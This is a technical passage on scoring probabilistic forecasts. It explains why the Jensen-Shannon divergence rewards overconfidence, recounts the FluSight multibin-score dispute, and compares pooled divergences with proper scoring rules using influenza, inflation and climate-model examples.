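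Smoothing replaces the point mass with a distribution centred on the outcome, such as a normal distribution with standard deviation $h$. If the forecast is $N(0,1)$ and the outcome is 0, the JSD is zero when $h = 1$ and approaches $\log 2$ as $h$ shrinks, so the evaluator can produce any value between the two by choosing $h$. A small $h$ favours forecasts that are too narrow, as small bins do. A very large $h$ favours forecasts that are too wide, as smoothing the outcome does under the CRPS. At some $h$ in between, the best-scoring forecast has the right spread, but the evaluator would have to know the true distribution to find that $h$.

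Neither method gives credit for a near miss outside the chosen range. If the temperature is 23.0 °C and the bins are 0.1 °C wide, a forecaster certain of 22.8 °C and one certain of −40 °C both score $\log 2$. For forecasts with some spread, a miss by one bin gets the same score as a miss by fifty if the forecaster gave the two bins equal probability.

### Images and raw series

In *Visual Time Series Forecasting* (2021), Cohen, Sood and colleagues at J. P. Morgan use the JSD both to train a forecasting model and to judge it. They turn a time series into an 80-by-80-pixel image in which columns represent time and rows represent values. The brightness values in each column add up to 1, so the column is a probability distribution. A neural network produces an image that continues the series. Its training loss is the JSD between each predicted column and the true one, summed over the columns.

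The true column comes from one observed value, so this is close to the single-outcome case. *Visual Time Series Forecasting* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, notes that most of the information lies on fine lines and most of the image is blank. If a true column had only one bright pixel, $J(p)$ would apply exactly, and a network that minimised the loss would learn to give 82% to a pixel whose true probability is 70%. Cohen and colleagues present the predicted columns as built-in estimates of uncertainty, but their four accuracy measures do not include interval coverage, which could show whether those estimates are too narrow.

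The JSD also depends on how thickly the true line is drawn. In one illustration from the paper, the true column puts 75% on the middle of five pixels, while the prediction puts 20% there and 63% on the pixel next to it. The JSD is 0.196, but it would be 0.423 if the true column put everything on the middle pixel.

The paper compares the network with methods that forecast single values, after converting their forecasts into images. On simulated series that tend to return to their average, the mean absolute scaled error was 0.748 for the network and 0.736 for ARIMA, a standard statistical method. The JSDs were 0.257 for the network and 0.556 for ARIMA. Cohen and colleagues conclude that image-based measures capture forecast quality more consistently than traditional ones. However, a thin forecast line gets nearly the maximum JSD wherever it misses the true line by a pixel or two, while a blurred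 forecast centred just as far away still has some overlap with the true line. The gap in JSD is therefore partly due to the network issuing a distribution and ARIMA a single number.

A different problem arises when analysts apply the JSD to a raw series of outcomes and forecasts. permetrics includes the JSD among its regression metrics, with a warning that using it on ordinary continuous values without normalising them can give meaningless results. Suppose actual sales over four weeks are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the forecasts are 20, 40, 60 and 80. The JSD of these raw numbers is 8.5, about twelve times its maximum for probability distributions. Dividing each series by its total avoids this but makes the two series identical, so the JSD is zero even though every forecast was twice the actual sales. After normalisation, the JSD compares how the two series divide their totals among the weeks,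 and the calculation does not include the forecaster's uncertainty about any one week.

### The FluSight dispute

Another way to handle narrow bins is to widen the target, so that probability near the outcome also counts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did this in FluSight, its annual influenza forecasting competition. Forecasters assigned probabilities to possible weeks for the start and peak of the season, and to levels of influenza-like illness in bins of 0.1 percentage points.

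CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* explains an early version of the rule with an example. A forecaster gives a 20% chance that the flu season starts in week 44, 30% for week 45 and 10% for week 46, and it starts in week 45. The rule adds the three probabilities and takes the logarithm of the total, 60%. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, the penalty is 0.51, compared with 1.20 under the ordinary logarithmic score. The organisers later counted five bins on each side of the outcome for levels of illness, but kept one week on each side for timing.

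This rule became known as the multibin logarithmic score. Nicholas Reich and colleagues, who took part in the competition, argued that it measured "accuracy of practical significance". A hospital, for example, may not need to know whether influenza-like illness will account for 3.1% or 3.3% of visits. The score is also less sensitive to later corrections of the data, which can move the recorded outcome into a neighbouring bin. A dozen scientific papers had used it by 2019.

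That year the statistician Johannes Bracher objected in a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the score was improper, as Reich and colleagues had themselves mentioned. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) explains that adding up the probabilities of the outcome's bin and the $d$ bins on each side gives the same penalty, apart from a constant, as applying the ordinary logarithmic score to a blurred forecast, in which each bin's probability is spread evenly over itself and those neighbours. Since the logarithmic score is proper, the forecaster wants the *blurred* forecast to match the truth, and so has an incentive to submit a sharper one.

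Three of Bracher's examples for the peak week, with one week counted on each side, show how strange the best report can be.

| What the forecaster believes | Best report | Expected penalty if honest | Expected penalty of the best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3, 4 and 5 equally likely | Week 4 for certain | 0.270 | 0 |
| Week 4: 33%; weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6: 17% each | Weeks 3 and 5: 50% each | 0.637 | 0.462 |
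| Week 2: 60%; week 3: 20%; week 4: 12.5%; week 5: 5%; week 6: 2.5% | Week 3: 91%; week 5: 9% | 0.417 | 0.256 |

In the second example, the best report assigns zero probability to the most likely week. In the third, it moves the most likely week from week 2 to week 3.

Bracher then applied the same method to national forecasts that a strong team from Los Alamos National Laboratory submitted in the 2016–17 season. He replaced each forecast with the one that would have the best expected score if the team's own forecast were correct. This improved the average score for all seven targets. For illness one week ahead, the penalty fell from 0.30 to 0.19, so the typical probability within the scored window rose from about 74% to 83%. The altered forecasts were spikes separated by gaps, and Bracher thought they were unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

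He strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score deliberately, but he worried that teams often tune their models to whatever measure the organisers will use, which could produce the same distortion without anyone noticing. At least one team had partly avoided this. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* describes choosing the weights for a combined forecast with the ordinary single-bin (or "unibin") score, because that score is proper.

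Reich and colleagues replied to the letter by discussing how useful different scoring rules are in public health. Usefulness is a fair concern, because officials have to understand the scores as well as the forecasts, but a score that is easy to interpret can still be a bad basis for a competition. Bracher suggested ranking forecasters with a proper score and reporting simpler measures alongside it, which would give officials what they need without rewarding distorted forecasts.

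The CDC changed the rule from the 2019–20 season and counted only the probability assigned to the observed bin. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (Turtle, Riley and colleagues, 2021) attributes the change to Bracher's work and the response to it. The new rule still limited the penalty to 10, as *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes.

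By 2020, Bracher and Reich were working together on scores for COVID-19 forecasts. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), Bracher, Ray, Reich and colleagues call the multibin score improper and recommend the weighted interval score for forecasts that consist of quantiles. FluSight later adopted the weighted interval score too, and *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) uses it, along with interval coverage, to judge forecasts of weekly hospital admissions.

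The weighted interval score is proper and also rewards forecasts for being close to the outcome, which was the purpose of the multibin score. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast has a mean of 60 cases and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. The first forecast does slightly better on the logarithmic score, with a penalty of 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider distribution gave 190 cases a little more probability. The second does better on the weighted interval score, with a penalty of 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are generally closer to 190.

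### Is boundedness worth the bias?

The best argument for the JSD is that no single period can dominate the average. With the logarithmic score, a single observed outcome that was given zero probability makes the average infinite, even if the cause was only a recording error or software rounding a small probability down to zero.

Some proper scores also stay finite when the forecast ruled out the outcome. The Brier score is strictly proper and never exceeds 2, so an evaluator who wants a scale from 0 to 1 can halve it. The CRPS has no upper limit, but it is finite for any forecast with a finite mean. Bracher and colleagues see a practical advantage in not having to choose an arbitrary cut-off for the CRPS. They add that whether a missed outcome deserves an extreme penalty depends on the application, and that the CRPS can seem lenient in some contexts.

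Even a crude limit on the logarithmic score distorts forecasts less than the JSD does. Bracher and colleagues point out that FluSight's limit of 10 makes the score improper. For a bin with a small true probability $g$, an honest forecaster has an expected penalty of about $g - g\log g$, where the first term comes from having slightly less probability for all the other bins. A forecaster who gives the bin zero has an expected penalty of $10g$. Zero is therefore the better report only if $\log g$ is below −9, which means a probability of less than about 1 in 8,100. Under the JSD, the best report for an event with a true probability of 1 in 10 is about 1 in 500.

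An evaluator can also limit the forecasts instead of the penalty. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combines forecasts from several AI models on yes-or-no questions, then raises any combined probability below 5% to 5% and lowers any above 95% to 95%. This keeps the logarithmic score finite. If an evaluator did this to every submission, an honest report would still have the lowest expected penalty, because its adjusted value would be the closest one allowed to the forecaster's actual belief. However, the score would no longer be strictly proper, because reports of 1% and 4% would receive the same score.

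The bias would also matter less if evaluators used the JSD only to compare finished forecasts, and nobody used it to train or tune a model. But evaluators would still prefer some overconfident forecasters to an honest one, even if nobody had tried to exploit the measure. Boundedness is not a good enough reason to accept this, since a bounded score can be proper.

### Comparing two distributions

The JSD is much more useful for comparing two distributions, for example to measure how much two forecasters disagree. That comparison doesn't involve an outcome, and neither forecast is the truth, so a symmetric measure makes sense.

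Aitchison and colleagues asked five AI models for probabilities on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament, and measured disagreement between each pair of models by averaging their JSD over the questions. They judged accuracy with a proper score, a rescaled logarithmic score that gives 0 points to a forecast of 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. Most of the models made very similar forecasts, but Grok 4 and a model that the researchers had trained for forecasting disagreed more with the rest. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it ranked only third on its own. Leaving out the trained model lowered it by about 0.6 points, and leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The JSD therefore helped to explain why a model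 was valuable to the group.

The outcome can itself be a distribution. Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries*, forecast how deaths in a population are distributed over ages from 0 to 110 and above. They compare the forecast with the distribution observed each year for each country and sex, using the JSD and a symmetric version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Across 24 countries, a method based on cumulative distributions did better on average than one based on the logarithms of ratios, at every forecast horizon and under both measures.

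The Jensen-Shannon divergence may add little in this case. Shang and Haberman's formula allows different choices for the middle distribution, and their example uses the geometric mean, $\sqrt{PQ}$, instead of the equal mixture. With that choice, the formula reduces to one quarter of the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it would always give the same ranking as that divergence and would no longer have the upper limit of $\log 2$.

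*Statistical treatment of convolutional neural network super-resolution of inland surface wind* (2022) tests a neural network that adds fine detail to coarse wind data. Each grid cell is 100 km across and contains roughly 1,100 wind speeds, spaced 3 km apart. The researchers compare the predicted and true distributions of these speeds using the square root of the JSD, which they chose partly because a scale from 0 to 1 is easier to interpret than an unbounded one. The comparison suits their aim of measuring how much the wind varies within a cell, but it would not detect a map with the right speeds in the wrong places.

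The JSD is still improper in these cases, but its bias can be negligible. Suppose the share of deaths above age 80 will be 60% with probability 0.7 and 40% with probability 0.3. The average share is 54%, and the forecast with the lowest expected JSD is 54.05%. With a single death, the share can only be 100% or 0%. If these have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 70%, but the forecast with the lowest expected JSD is 82%. The bias is large when the possible outcomes are point masses far from each other, and it nearly disappears when they are very similar distributions.

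## Pooling the periods: comparing average forecasts with the histogram of outcomes

The Jensen-Shannon divergence works better when both distributions have some spread, but a single outcome has none. An evaluator can get round this by pooling the periods. The outcomes from all $n$ periods form a histogram, and averaging the forecasts gives one distribution to compare with it. As cumulative distribution functions, the two are

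$$\bar F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} F_t(x), \qquad \hat G(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{y_t \le x\}.$$

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of a temperature above 25 °C on each of four days as 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. The average is 50%, so if two of the four days are that hot, the average forecast matches the observed frequency exactly at that threshold. A full comparison covers every threshold, usually with a divergence between the average forecast $\bar F$ and the distribution of outcomes $\hat G$.

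### Marginal calibration

Gneiting and colleagues call a forecaster marginally calibrated if the average forecast and the average true distribution approach the same limit over a long record:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} F_t(x) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} G_t(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

The right-hand side is unobservable, but they prove that if outcomes far apart in time are close to independent, $\hat G$ converges to the limit of $\bar F$ exactly when the forecaster is marginally calibrated. A pooled comparison therefore tests marginal calibration. For weather forecasts, marginal calibration means that the forecast climate equals the actual climate, which assumes that the climate is stable enough for a limit to exist.

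When Gneiting and colleagues plotted $\bar F(x) - \hat G(x)$ for their wind speed forecasts, they found a fault in their best method, even though its PIT histogram looked uniform. Hourly wind speeds below 1 metre per second almost never occurred at the site, but the forecasts gave some probability to a speed of exactly zero, because the method started from a normal distribution and moved any probability below zero onto zero. Discarding the probability below zero and rescaling the rest gave a small but consistent improvement.

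The pooled comparison also catches two of the artificial forecasters that the PIT histogram missed.

| Forecaster | Average forecast over a long record | Its variance | PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $N(0, 2)$ | 2 | Flat |
| Climatological | $N(0, 2)$ | 2 | Flat |
| Sign-biased | $N(0, 2)$ | 2 | U-shaped |
| Unfocused | ½ $N(0, 2)$ + ¼ $N(-1, 2)$ + ¼ $N(1, 2)$ | 2.5 | Flat |
| Hamill's | Equal mixture of $N(-½, 2)$, $N(½, 2)$ and $N(0, 2.69)$ | 2.4 | Almost flat |

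The outcomes follow $N(0, 2)$, so the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster fail this comparison. The upward and downward shifts in their forecasts cancel in the PIT histogram but widen the average forecast. The differences are small. The unfocused forecaster's average forecast gives a 17.2% chance of an outcome below −1.5, while 14.4% of outcomes fall there, and an evaluator would need several hundred periods to notice the gap.

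The sign-biased forecaster, which the PIT histogram did catch, passes.

### Shuffling the forecasts

In the four-day example, the average forecast $\bar F$ and the histogram of outcomes $\hat G$ agree whether the hot days were the last two, as the forecaster expected, or the first two. Neither depends on which forecast belongs to which outcome, so shuffling the forecasts among the periods would leave every divergence between $\bar F$ and $\hat G$ unchanged.

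Shuffling the ideal forecaster's distributions among the periods would make the forecasts much worse. The mean absolute error of the median rises from 0.80 to 1.38, which is worse than the climatological forecaster's 1.13. The sign-biased forecaster is similar. Since $\mu_t$ is as likely to be positive as negative, $N(-\mu_t, 1)$ and $N(\mu_t, 1)$ produce the same collection of forecasts over a long record. The sign-biased forecaster therefore matches the long-run histogram perfectly, but it issues its forecasts in the wrong periods, so its average CRPS is far worse than the climatological forecaster's.

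Machete (2012), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, gives an example of forecasts that contain no information about the outcome. The outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In each period, the forecaster divides this range into $n$ equal slices, picks one at random and spreads all the probability evenly over it. The average forecast is uniform, so the forecaster is marginally calibrated. With ten slices, however, 90% of outcomes fall where the forecast assigned zero probability. The forecasts are also ten times narrower than the ideal forecast, so preferring the sharpest marginally calibrated forecaster would be a serious mistake.

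*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes a more common version, in which the forecast is made of a few random draws from the long-run distribution, such as five past years picked from a weather record. This forecast is marginally calibrated however few draws it contains, even if the forecaster picks one past year at random and predicts its temperature with certainty.

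Pooling can also make a change to the forecasts look better than it is. Machete examined Bank of England inflation forecasts from 1993 to 2005, with 44 forecasts at each lead time. For each lead time, Machete averaged the forecasts and measured the squared Hellinger distance between that average and the long-run distribution of inflation. Mixing every forecast with the long-run distribution, and adjusting its spread, reduced the distance at all lead times considered. This is partly automatic, because the mixing pulls the average towards the distribution it is compared with. A forecaster who issued only the long-run distribution would have a distance of zero. Machete chose the mixing weights using the logarithmic score, which compares each forecast with its own outcome, so the mixing may well have improved the forecasts, but the reduced distance isn't good evidence that it did.

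Splitting the record recovers some of the lost information. In periods when the sign-biased forecaster's median is positive, the average forecast has a mean of 0.80 and the outcomes have a mean of −0.80. If the evaluator pooled only periods with identical forecasts, the comparison would become a test of auto-calibration and would need as much data as that test does.

### Divergences that are fair to the truth

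An evaluator who pools still has to choose a divergence. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues study the simplest case, where one forecast $F$ faces $k$ independent outcomes from the same distribution $G$. Let $\hat G_k$ be the distribution that gives each of the $k$ outcomes a probability of $1/k$. A divergence $d$ is $k$-proper if

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(G, \hat G_k) \le \mathbb{E}\,d(F, \hat G_k) \quad \text{for all } F \text{ and } G.$$

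This extends the 1-proper condition from a single outcome to $k$ outcomes: on average, no forecast beats the truth.

They prove that the divergence of any proper score is $k$-proper for every $k$. Such a divergence has the form $d(F, G) = S(F, G) - S(G, G)$, so its value for the $k$ outcomes is

$$d(F, \hat G_k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S(F, y_i) - S(\hat G_k, \hat G_k).$$

Each outcome comes from $G$, so the expected value of the first term is $S(F, G)$. The second term depends only on the outcomes. The expected divergence is therefore $S(F, G)$ minus a quantity that doesn't depend on $F$, and it is lowest at $F = G$ because $S$ is proper. The outcomes need not be independent, as long as each has the distribution $G$.

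For an event with true probability $g$, suppose the forecaster reports $p$ and the event happens in a share $\hat q$ of $k$ independent cases. The expected squared gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(p - \hat q)^2 = (p - g)^2 + \frac{g(1-g)}{k}.$$

More cases reduce the second term, which is noise, but the best report is $g$ even with one case.

The proof also shows that these divergences rank fixed forecasts in the same order as the forecasts' average scores. The only advantage of building a histogram over scoring the outcomes one at a time is therefore a scale on which a perfect match is zero. If the forecasts vary, comparing $\bar F$ with the histogram amounts to scoring a forecaster who issued $\bar F$ in every period. The ideal, climatological and sign-biased forecasters all have $\bar F = N(0, 2)$, so the pooled comparison gives all three the climatological forecaster's result.

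### Divergences that fail with few outcomes

Many popular divergences are not $k$-proper. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give examples for three of them, using simulation for the larger values of $k$.

| Measure | Truth | Wrong forecast with a lower expected distance | Number of outcomes, $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 (area metric) | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Equal probabilities on $1/(k+1), 2/(k+1), \dots, k/(k+1)$ | 1 to 25 |
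| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Equal probabilities on $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$ | 1 to 5 |
| Hellinger | An event with a probability of 25% | 20% | 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 |

With one outcome, the wrong forecast in the first row is a point mass at one half. Its average Wasserstein-1 distance from the outcome is 1/4, compared with 1/3 for the truth. With more outcomes, the wrong forecast has more spikes and becomes more like the truth. Its variance is 82% of the true variance with 10 outcomes and 92% with 25. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues conclude that the measure encourages simulations with too little spread. In the Kolmogorov-Smirnov example, the wrong forecast's variance is instead 40% too high at $k = 5$.

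For the Hellinger distance, their paper gives the wrong report as 10%, but by exact calculation 10% beats the truth only with one or two outcomes. A report of 20% produces their list. The list has gaps because the event's observed share can take only certain values. It can be exactly 20% with 5 or 10 outcomes, and exactly 25% with 4 or 8.

The Wasserstein-1 distance can favour a false report even with more than 25 outcomes. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, the best report for some uncertain quantity is a certainty. For example, if we code a rare event as 1 and its absence as 0, the distance between the forecast probability $p$ and the observed share $\hat q$ is $|p - \hat q|$, and the best report is the median of $\hat q$. An event with a probability of 2% has a 60% chance of not happening in any of 25 cases, so the median share is zero and the best report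 is that the event is impossible. With 100 cases, the same is true of an event with a probability of 0.5%.

All three measures have a weaker property, asymptotic propriety, which requires the inequality to hold only in the limit as $k$ grows. A divergence has this property if $d(G, \hat G_k)$ stays bounded and tends to zero as $k$ grows, since no forecast can score below zero. This condition is easy to satisfy, but it doesn't establish how many outcomes are enough. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues note that the length of the record often fixes $k$, and they advise ranking models with a divergence that is $k$-proper for every $k$.

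### How many outcomes the Jensen-Shannon divergence needs

The JSD is also asymptotically proper if the evaluator keeps the bins fixed. The table shows how the best report changes for an event with a true probability of 10%.

| Number of outcomes | Expected number of events | Report with the lowest expected JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.8% |

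We can get a general rule by setting the slope of the expected JSD to zero and expanding for large $k$. With $b$ bins and true probabilities $g_i$, the best report is approximately

$$p_i \approx g_i + \frac{b\,g_i - 1}{4k}.$$

The best report is too high in bins with more than an equal share of the probability and too low in the others. In an unlikely bin, it is too low by at most about $1/(4k)$, or $1/(4kg_i)$ as a fraction of $g_i$, where $kg_i$ is the number of outcomes expected in the bin. With five expected outcomes, the report is up to about 5% too low, and with 25, up to about 1%. A large total number of outcomes does not help much if the evaluator cares about the tails and most outcomes fall in a few central bins.

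Even a perfect forecast has a positive JSD, because a finite histogram does not exactly match the true distribution. With natural logarithms, $b$ bins and $k$ independent outcomes, its expected JSD is about $(b-1)/(8k)$. For 20 bins and 100 outcomes this is 0.024, about the same as the JSD between two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.44 standard deviations. A JSD of 0.024 in this case therefore does not show that the forecast is wrong.

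*TemperatureGAN* (2023) presents a neural network that generates regional temperatures and proposes comparing them with real ones by estimating the JSD from binned data. This avoids the problem of having only one outcome per period, and the remaining bias is small if each bin contains many data points.

### Climate simulations

Pooling suits a climate simulation because its dates do not refer to particular days in the real world. A free-running simulation starts from some state of the atmosphere and then develops its own weather. Singh, Brunstein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations*, explain that two possible histories of the atmosphere stay similar for a few weeks at most, after which their departures from normal are completely uncorrelated. A heatwave in the simulated July of 1976 is therefore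 not a forecast of one in the real July of 1976. Comparing the two day by day would penalise even a perfect simulation for having different weather, and shuffling its years loses little. Shuffling loses more with a weather forecast, which is useful because it refers to a particular day.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues used this approach to rank 15 climate models by their simulations of the hottest temperature of each year in Europe from 1961 to 1990. In each of 154 grid boxes covering the region, they compared the distribution of a model's annual maxima with that from a re-analysis, which reconstructs past global weather from historical observations. They used one simulation from each model and two re-analyses, ERA-40 from Europe and NCEP-1 from the United States. Their main measure was the divergence of the CRPS, which is $k$-proper for every $k$. They call it the integrated quadratic distance;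 it is called the integrated squared distance here.

Averaged over the boxes, three models were about as close to the re-analyses as the re-analyses were to each other: ECHAM5/MPI-OM from Germany, GFDL-CM2.1 from the United States and MRI-CGCM2.3.2 from Japan. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues consider this the best performance one could reasonably hope for. This standard is demanding because both re-analyses describe the same 30 years of weather, while a model's 30 maxima come from its own simulated weather. If annual maxima have a standard deviation of 2 °C, two independent sets of 30 from the same distribution have an expected distance of about 0.075 °C by chance alone.

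A second measure, the squared difference between the means, gave similar rankings, which suggests that the models differed mostly in how hot their hottest days were on average. The analysis treats each box separately, so it can't show whether a model produces heatwaves of a realistic size, covering many boxes at once.

*Evaluation of CMIP5 and CMIP6 simulations of historical surface air temperature extremes* (2020) applies the integrated squared distance to two later generations of models, using monthly extremes in Europe and North America. Several models again came as close to the reference data as another observational product did. The rankings changed with the region, season and choice of extreme, but not much with grid-box size. More of the newer models ranked near the top when the reference was ERA5, a recent re-analysis, but the two generations performed similarly against HadEX2, a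 dataset based on observations.

The choice of divergence also affects how models rank in practice. *Ranking IPCC Models Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020) uses a distance that is not $k$-proper. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) ranks 29 models of European summer temperatures by both the Wasserstein-1 distance and the integrated squared distance, and separates errors of location from errors of spread. The models' distributions were consistently wider than the observed ones. The Wasserstein-1 distance penalized this excess width more heavily, and HadCM3 ranked considerably worse under it.

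Resin and colleagues note that only the integrated squared distance is proper, but that it is rather insensitive to errors in spread. An evaluator who uses it should therefore check the spread separately.

Singh and colleagues used the integrated squared distance to test models that learn to simulate the atmosphere from past data. For each place and day of the year, they pooled 50 values from five simulations of ten years each and compared them with the ten ERA5 values for 2015 to 2024. Their formula corrects for the small samples, so a perfect simulation would score zero on average. ArchesWeatherGen, the model that generates random variations, did best overall.

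This comparison assumes that the climate did not change over the ten years, but the data show a warming trend. A simulation with the same ten years in reverse order, cooling instead of warming, would have given the same result. Singh and colleagues also plotted the annual average temperatures in order and found that their models did not fully capture the recent acceleration in warming.

Their simulations were only partly free-running because they used the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice for each month, so some events should occur in the right years. ArchesWeatherGen reproduced the strong El Niños of 1982–83 and 1997–98, but Singh and colleagues could see this only by comparing the simulation with the record year by year.

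## Proper scores and the divergence they estimate

Pooling loses the link between each forecast and its own outcome. An evaluator can keep it by scoring each forecast with a proper scoring rule and averaging the scores. The difference between two forecasters' average scores estimates how much further one is from the true distributions than the other, although nobody observes those distributions.

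### Divergence plus entropy

The divergence of a proper score is the expected extra penalty for issuing $F$ when the truth is $G$. Rearranging that definition gives

$$S(F, G) = d(F, G) + H(G), \qquad H(G) = S(G, G).$$

Waghmare and Ziegel call $H(G)$ the entropy of the score. It is the expected penalty when the forecast is the true distribution, so it measures how hard the outcome is to forecast.

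For the CRPS, we can check this one threshold at a time. The outcome is at most $x$ with probability $G(x)$, so the expected squared gap at that threshold is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\bigr)^2 = (F(x) - G(x))^2 + G(x)\,(1 - G(x)).$$

Integrating the first term over all thresholds gives the divergence, and integrating the second gives the entropy. For the logarithmic score, these are the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Shannon entropy, $-\int g(x)\log g(x)\,dx$.

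Now let forecasters A and B issue distributions $A_t$ and $B_t$ for the same $n$ periods. The entropy $H(G_t)$ can change from period to period, but it is the same for both of them and cancels when we subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(S(A_t, y_t) - S(B_t, y_t)\bigr)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(d(A_t, G_t) - d(B_t, G_t)\bigr).$$

An evaluator can calculate everything inside the square brackets from the forecasts and the outcomes.

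The entropy doesn't cancel when we score one forecaster alone. An average CRPS of 1.7 °C is about the best anyone could achieve where the true standard deviation is 3 °C, but it is poor where the true standard deviation is 2 °C, because the ideal forecaster would average 1.13 °C there. For the same reason, scores from different places or seasons are hard to compare. Evaluators often divide by the score of a reference forecast to get a skill score, but Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that this ratio can be improper even when the underlying score is proper.

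The difference in scores also doesn't depend on how much knowledge we assume when we define the truth. In the artificial world of the five forecasters, the outcome is $\mu_t$ plus noise with a variance of 1. If the truth is $N(\mu_t, 1)$, the ideal forecaster's Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero and the climatological forecaster's is 0.35. Suppose someone could predict half the variance of the noise. Relative to that person's knowledge, the entropy is 0.35 lower and both divergences are 0.35 higher, so the gap between them is the same. With perfect foresight, the truth is a point mass on the outcome, so the entropy of the CRPS is zero and the divergence equals the score.

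### Two forecasts of British inflation

The Bank of England and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) both publish density forecasts of British inflation every quarter. *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC* (Mitchell and Hall, 2005) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare their forecasts. This is difficult because the true density of inflation remains unknown even after the outcome is observed.

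Comparing two forecasts' divergences doesn't require knowing the true density, because it cancels when one divergence is subtracted from the other. Suppose that in an invented quarter the Bank's forecast has a density of 0.40 at the inflation rate that occurs, and NIESR's has 0.30. If the true density there is 0.50, the Bank's contribution to the divergence is $\log(0.50/0.40) = 0.22$ and NIESR's is $\log(0.50/0.30) = 0.51$. If the true density is 0.35, the contributions are −0.13 and 0.15. In both cases the Bank's contribution is lower by 0.29, which is $\log(0.40/0.30)$, the difference between the two logarithmic scores. Comparing forecasts by average logarithmic score is therefore equivalent to comparing them by estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence.

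Mitchell and Hall also use PITs to estimate how far each forecaster is from the truth. The density of a PIT is the true density divided by the forecast density, so its average logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In practice, they convert the PITs into values that should be independent and standard normal if the forecasts are correct, and test whether they are. This method needs no competing forecaster, but it detects only faults that make the PITs non-uniform or dependent. The climatological forecaster's PITs are uniform and independent, so its estimated divergence would be zero. Comparing its logarithmic score with the ideal forecaster's would give the missing 0.35.

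### Scores of the five forecasters

Gneiting and colleagues calculated both scores for four of the artificial forecasters over 10,000 simulated periods. The sign-biased forecaster's scores and all the divergences in the table were calculated exactly.

| Forecaster | Logarithmic score | Its divergence from the truth | CRPS | Its divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
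| Hamill's | 1.52 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Unfocused | 1.53 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Climatological | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Sign-biased | 3.42 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.83 |

The differences between the simulated scores are close to the exact differences in divergence. For example, the climatological forecaster's logarithmic score is 0.34 higher than the ideal forecaster's, and the exact difference in divergence is 0.35. An evaluator could have calculated the 0.34 without knowing $\mu_t$.

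For the sign-biased forecaster, the difference between the outcome and a draw from the forecast follows $N(0, 6)$ over many periods, so its average absolute value is 1.95. Half the average distance between two draws from the forecast is 0.56, and subtracting this gives the CRPS of 1.39.

The next table compares these results with the earlier checks, assuming a long record.

| Forecaster | Share of outcomes below median | PIT histogram | Pooled comparison | PIT histograms for groups of similar forecasts | Average proper score |
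|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Lowest |
| Climatological | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Higher |
| Unfocused | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Higher |
| Hamill's | Pass | Pass, in practice | Fail | Fail | Higher |
| Sign-biased | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Higher |

The climatological forecaster passes all four calibration checks, so the evaluator can discover its weakness only by comparing it with a better forecaster. If the ideal forecaster had not been included, Hamill's forecaster would have had the best scores in the table, and the evaluator could not have told from the scores alone that its forecasts were faulty.

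The average score also doesn't show what is wrong with a forecast. Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused forecaster have almost the same logarithmic score, but for different reasons. Hamill's forecaster varies both its centre and its spread, while the unfocused forecaster always has the same spread. An evaluator who wants to improve a forecast still needs the PIT histogram and the other checks.

### Useful information and wrong information

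We can get part of a diagnosis from the score itself by splitting it into three terms. Let $\bar G$ be the long-run distribution of outcomes and $G_F$ the distribution of outcomes in the periods when the forecaster issues $F$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(F, y) = H(\bar G) - \mathbb{E}\,d(\bar G, G_F) + \mathbb{E}\,d(F, G_F).$$

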